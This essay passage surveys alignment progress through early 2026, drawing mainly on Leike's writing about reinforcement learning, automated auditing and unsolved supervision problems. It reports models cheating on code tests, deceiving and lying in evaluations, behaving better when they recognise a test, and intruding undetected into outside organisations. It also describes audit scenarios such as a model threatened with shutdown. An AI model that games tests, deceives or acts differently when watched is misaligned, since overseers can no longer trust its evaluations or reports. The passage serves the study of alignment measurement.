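Some people have become more optimistic about alignment without concluding that the problem is nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one researcher, Dalrymple, thinks current models are more aligned than he anticipated, but the low end of his range for existential risk from AI is still 5%. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* criticizes casual optimists for citing Claude's niceness, which doesn't address the worry about long-horizon reinforcement learning. It still argues for some optimism because the first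 AI systems to transform the economy could be quite limited in many ways. That would help OpenAI's plan, which needs an AI research assistant to become useful before it becomes dangerous.

### A harder test in 2025

By January 2026, Leike had better evidence for optimism than InstructGPT. In *Alignment is not solved*, he explained that the growth of reinforcement learning had been a real test, because some theories predicted it would make models more agentic, teach them to pursue unaligned goals and lead them to deceive people.

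The early signs were bad. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 reached record rates of deception, though Anthropic reduced most of these before release. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about these signs, but he later said the memo "didn't age well".

According to Leike, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved around the same time, and he considered GPT-5.2 about as aligned as Opus 4.5.

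This result should persuade a skeptic more than InstructGPT's, because failure was a serious possibility and Leike himself had feared it. It supports the plan's general strategy of finding problems in current models and fixing them. It is weaker evidence for learning from human comparisons, because Anthropic used example data, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model to stop models from misbehaving as agents.

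Leike also now relied mainly on *automated auditing* instead of a preference win rate. Researchers give an AI agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that will be shut down unless it harms people. The agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model then judges the record of what happened.

An audit tests for bad behavior under pressure, so a model can't do well just by writing more attractive answers, as it can in a preference test. Leike called audits the best available measure of alignment, "albeit very imperfect".

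Test results can be misleading because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found a dataset that was causing much of this awareness in Opus 4.5 and removed it. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike concluded that awareness had some effect but explained little of the improvement, though he could not say whether this was true of other companies' models.

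Developers can also weaken the measure by using it to guide training. Leike said in his 80,000 Hours interview that methods for training a model should be separate from those for checking whether it is aligned, because a model trained on a test can pass it easily. InstructGPT's win rate was open to this criticism because labelers' preferences supplied both the training signal and the main result. Anthropic uses audits to decide which problems to fix. If it keeps adjusting the training until the audits look good, a good audit becomes weaker evidence of how the model behaves in situations the auditors didn't think of.

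This may already have happened with one improvement Leike cited. He wrote that misbehavior by agents had been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the tests and did much worse than Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar ones. *The perilous state of frontier AI* also describes later intrusions by AI models into outside organizations, some of which went unnoticed for months.

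### What remained unsolved

Leike wrote in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. He expected that once people no longer understood a model's actions on many tasks, alignment work would feel like improving a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. Transformer reports that Hubinger agreed the crucial problem was still ahead.

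Anthropic had spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise what he called hard fuzzy tasks, meaning difficult tasks with no clear way to tell whether an answer is right, and had made little progress. Alignment research is one of these tasks, so this is a direct problem for the last part of OpenAI's plan.

Leike thought researchers could work around it. They can measure progress in some areas, such as weak-to-strong generalization and the alignment of current models. AI systems could make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising by trying many of them and repeating the most interesting experiments. By then, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of its transcript reading. Even if people still had to make the difficult judgments, he expected automating the engineering to let them get much more done.

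A commenter on his essay objected that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors and criticize one another. If five independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time, but five copies of a model with the same blind spot could all miss it 20% of the time. Every stage of research also requires judgment, including choosing which results to plot and which patterns to report, so people can't check only a few fuzzy decisions.
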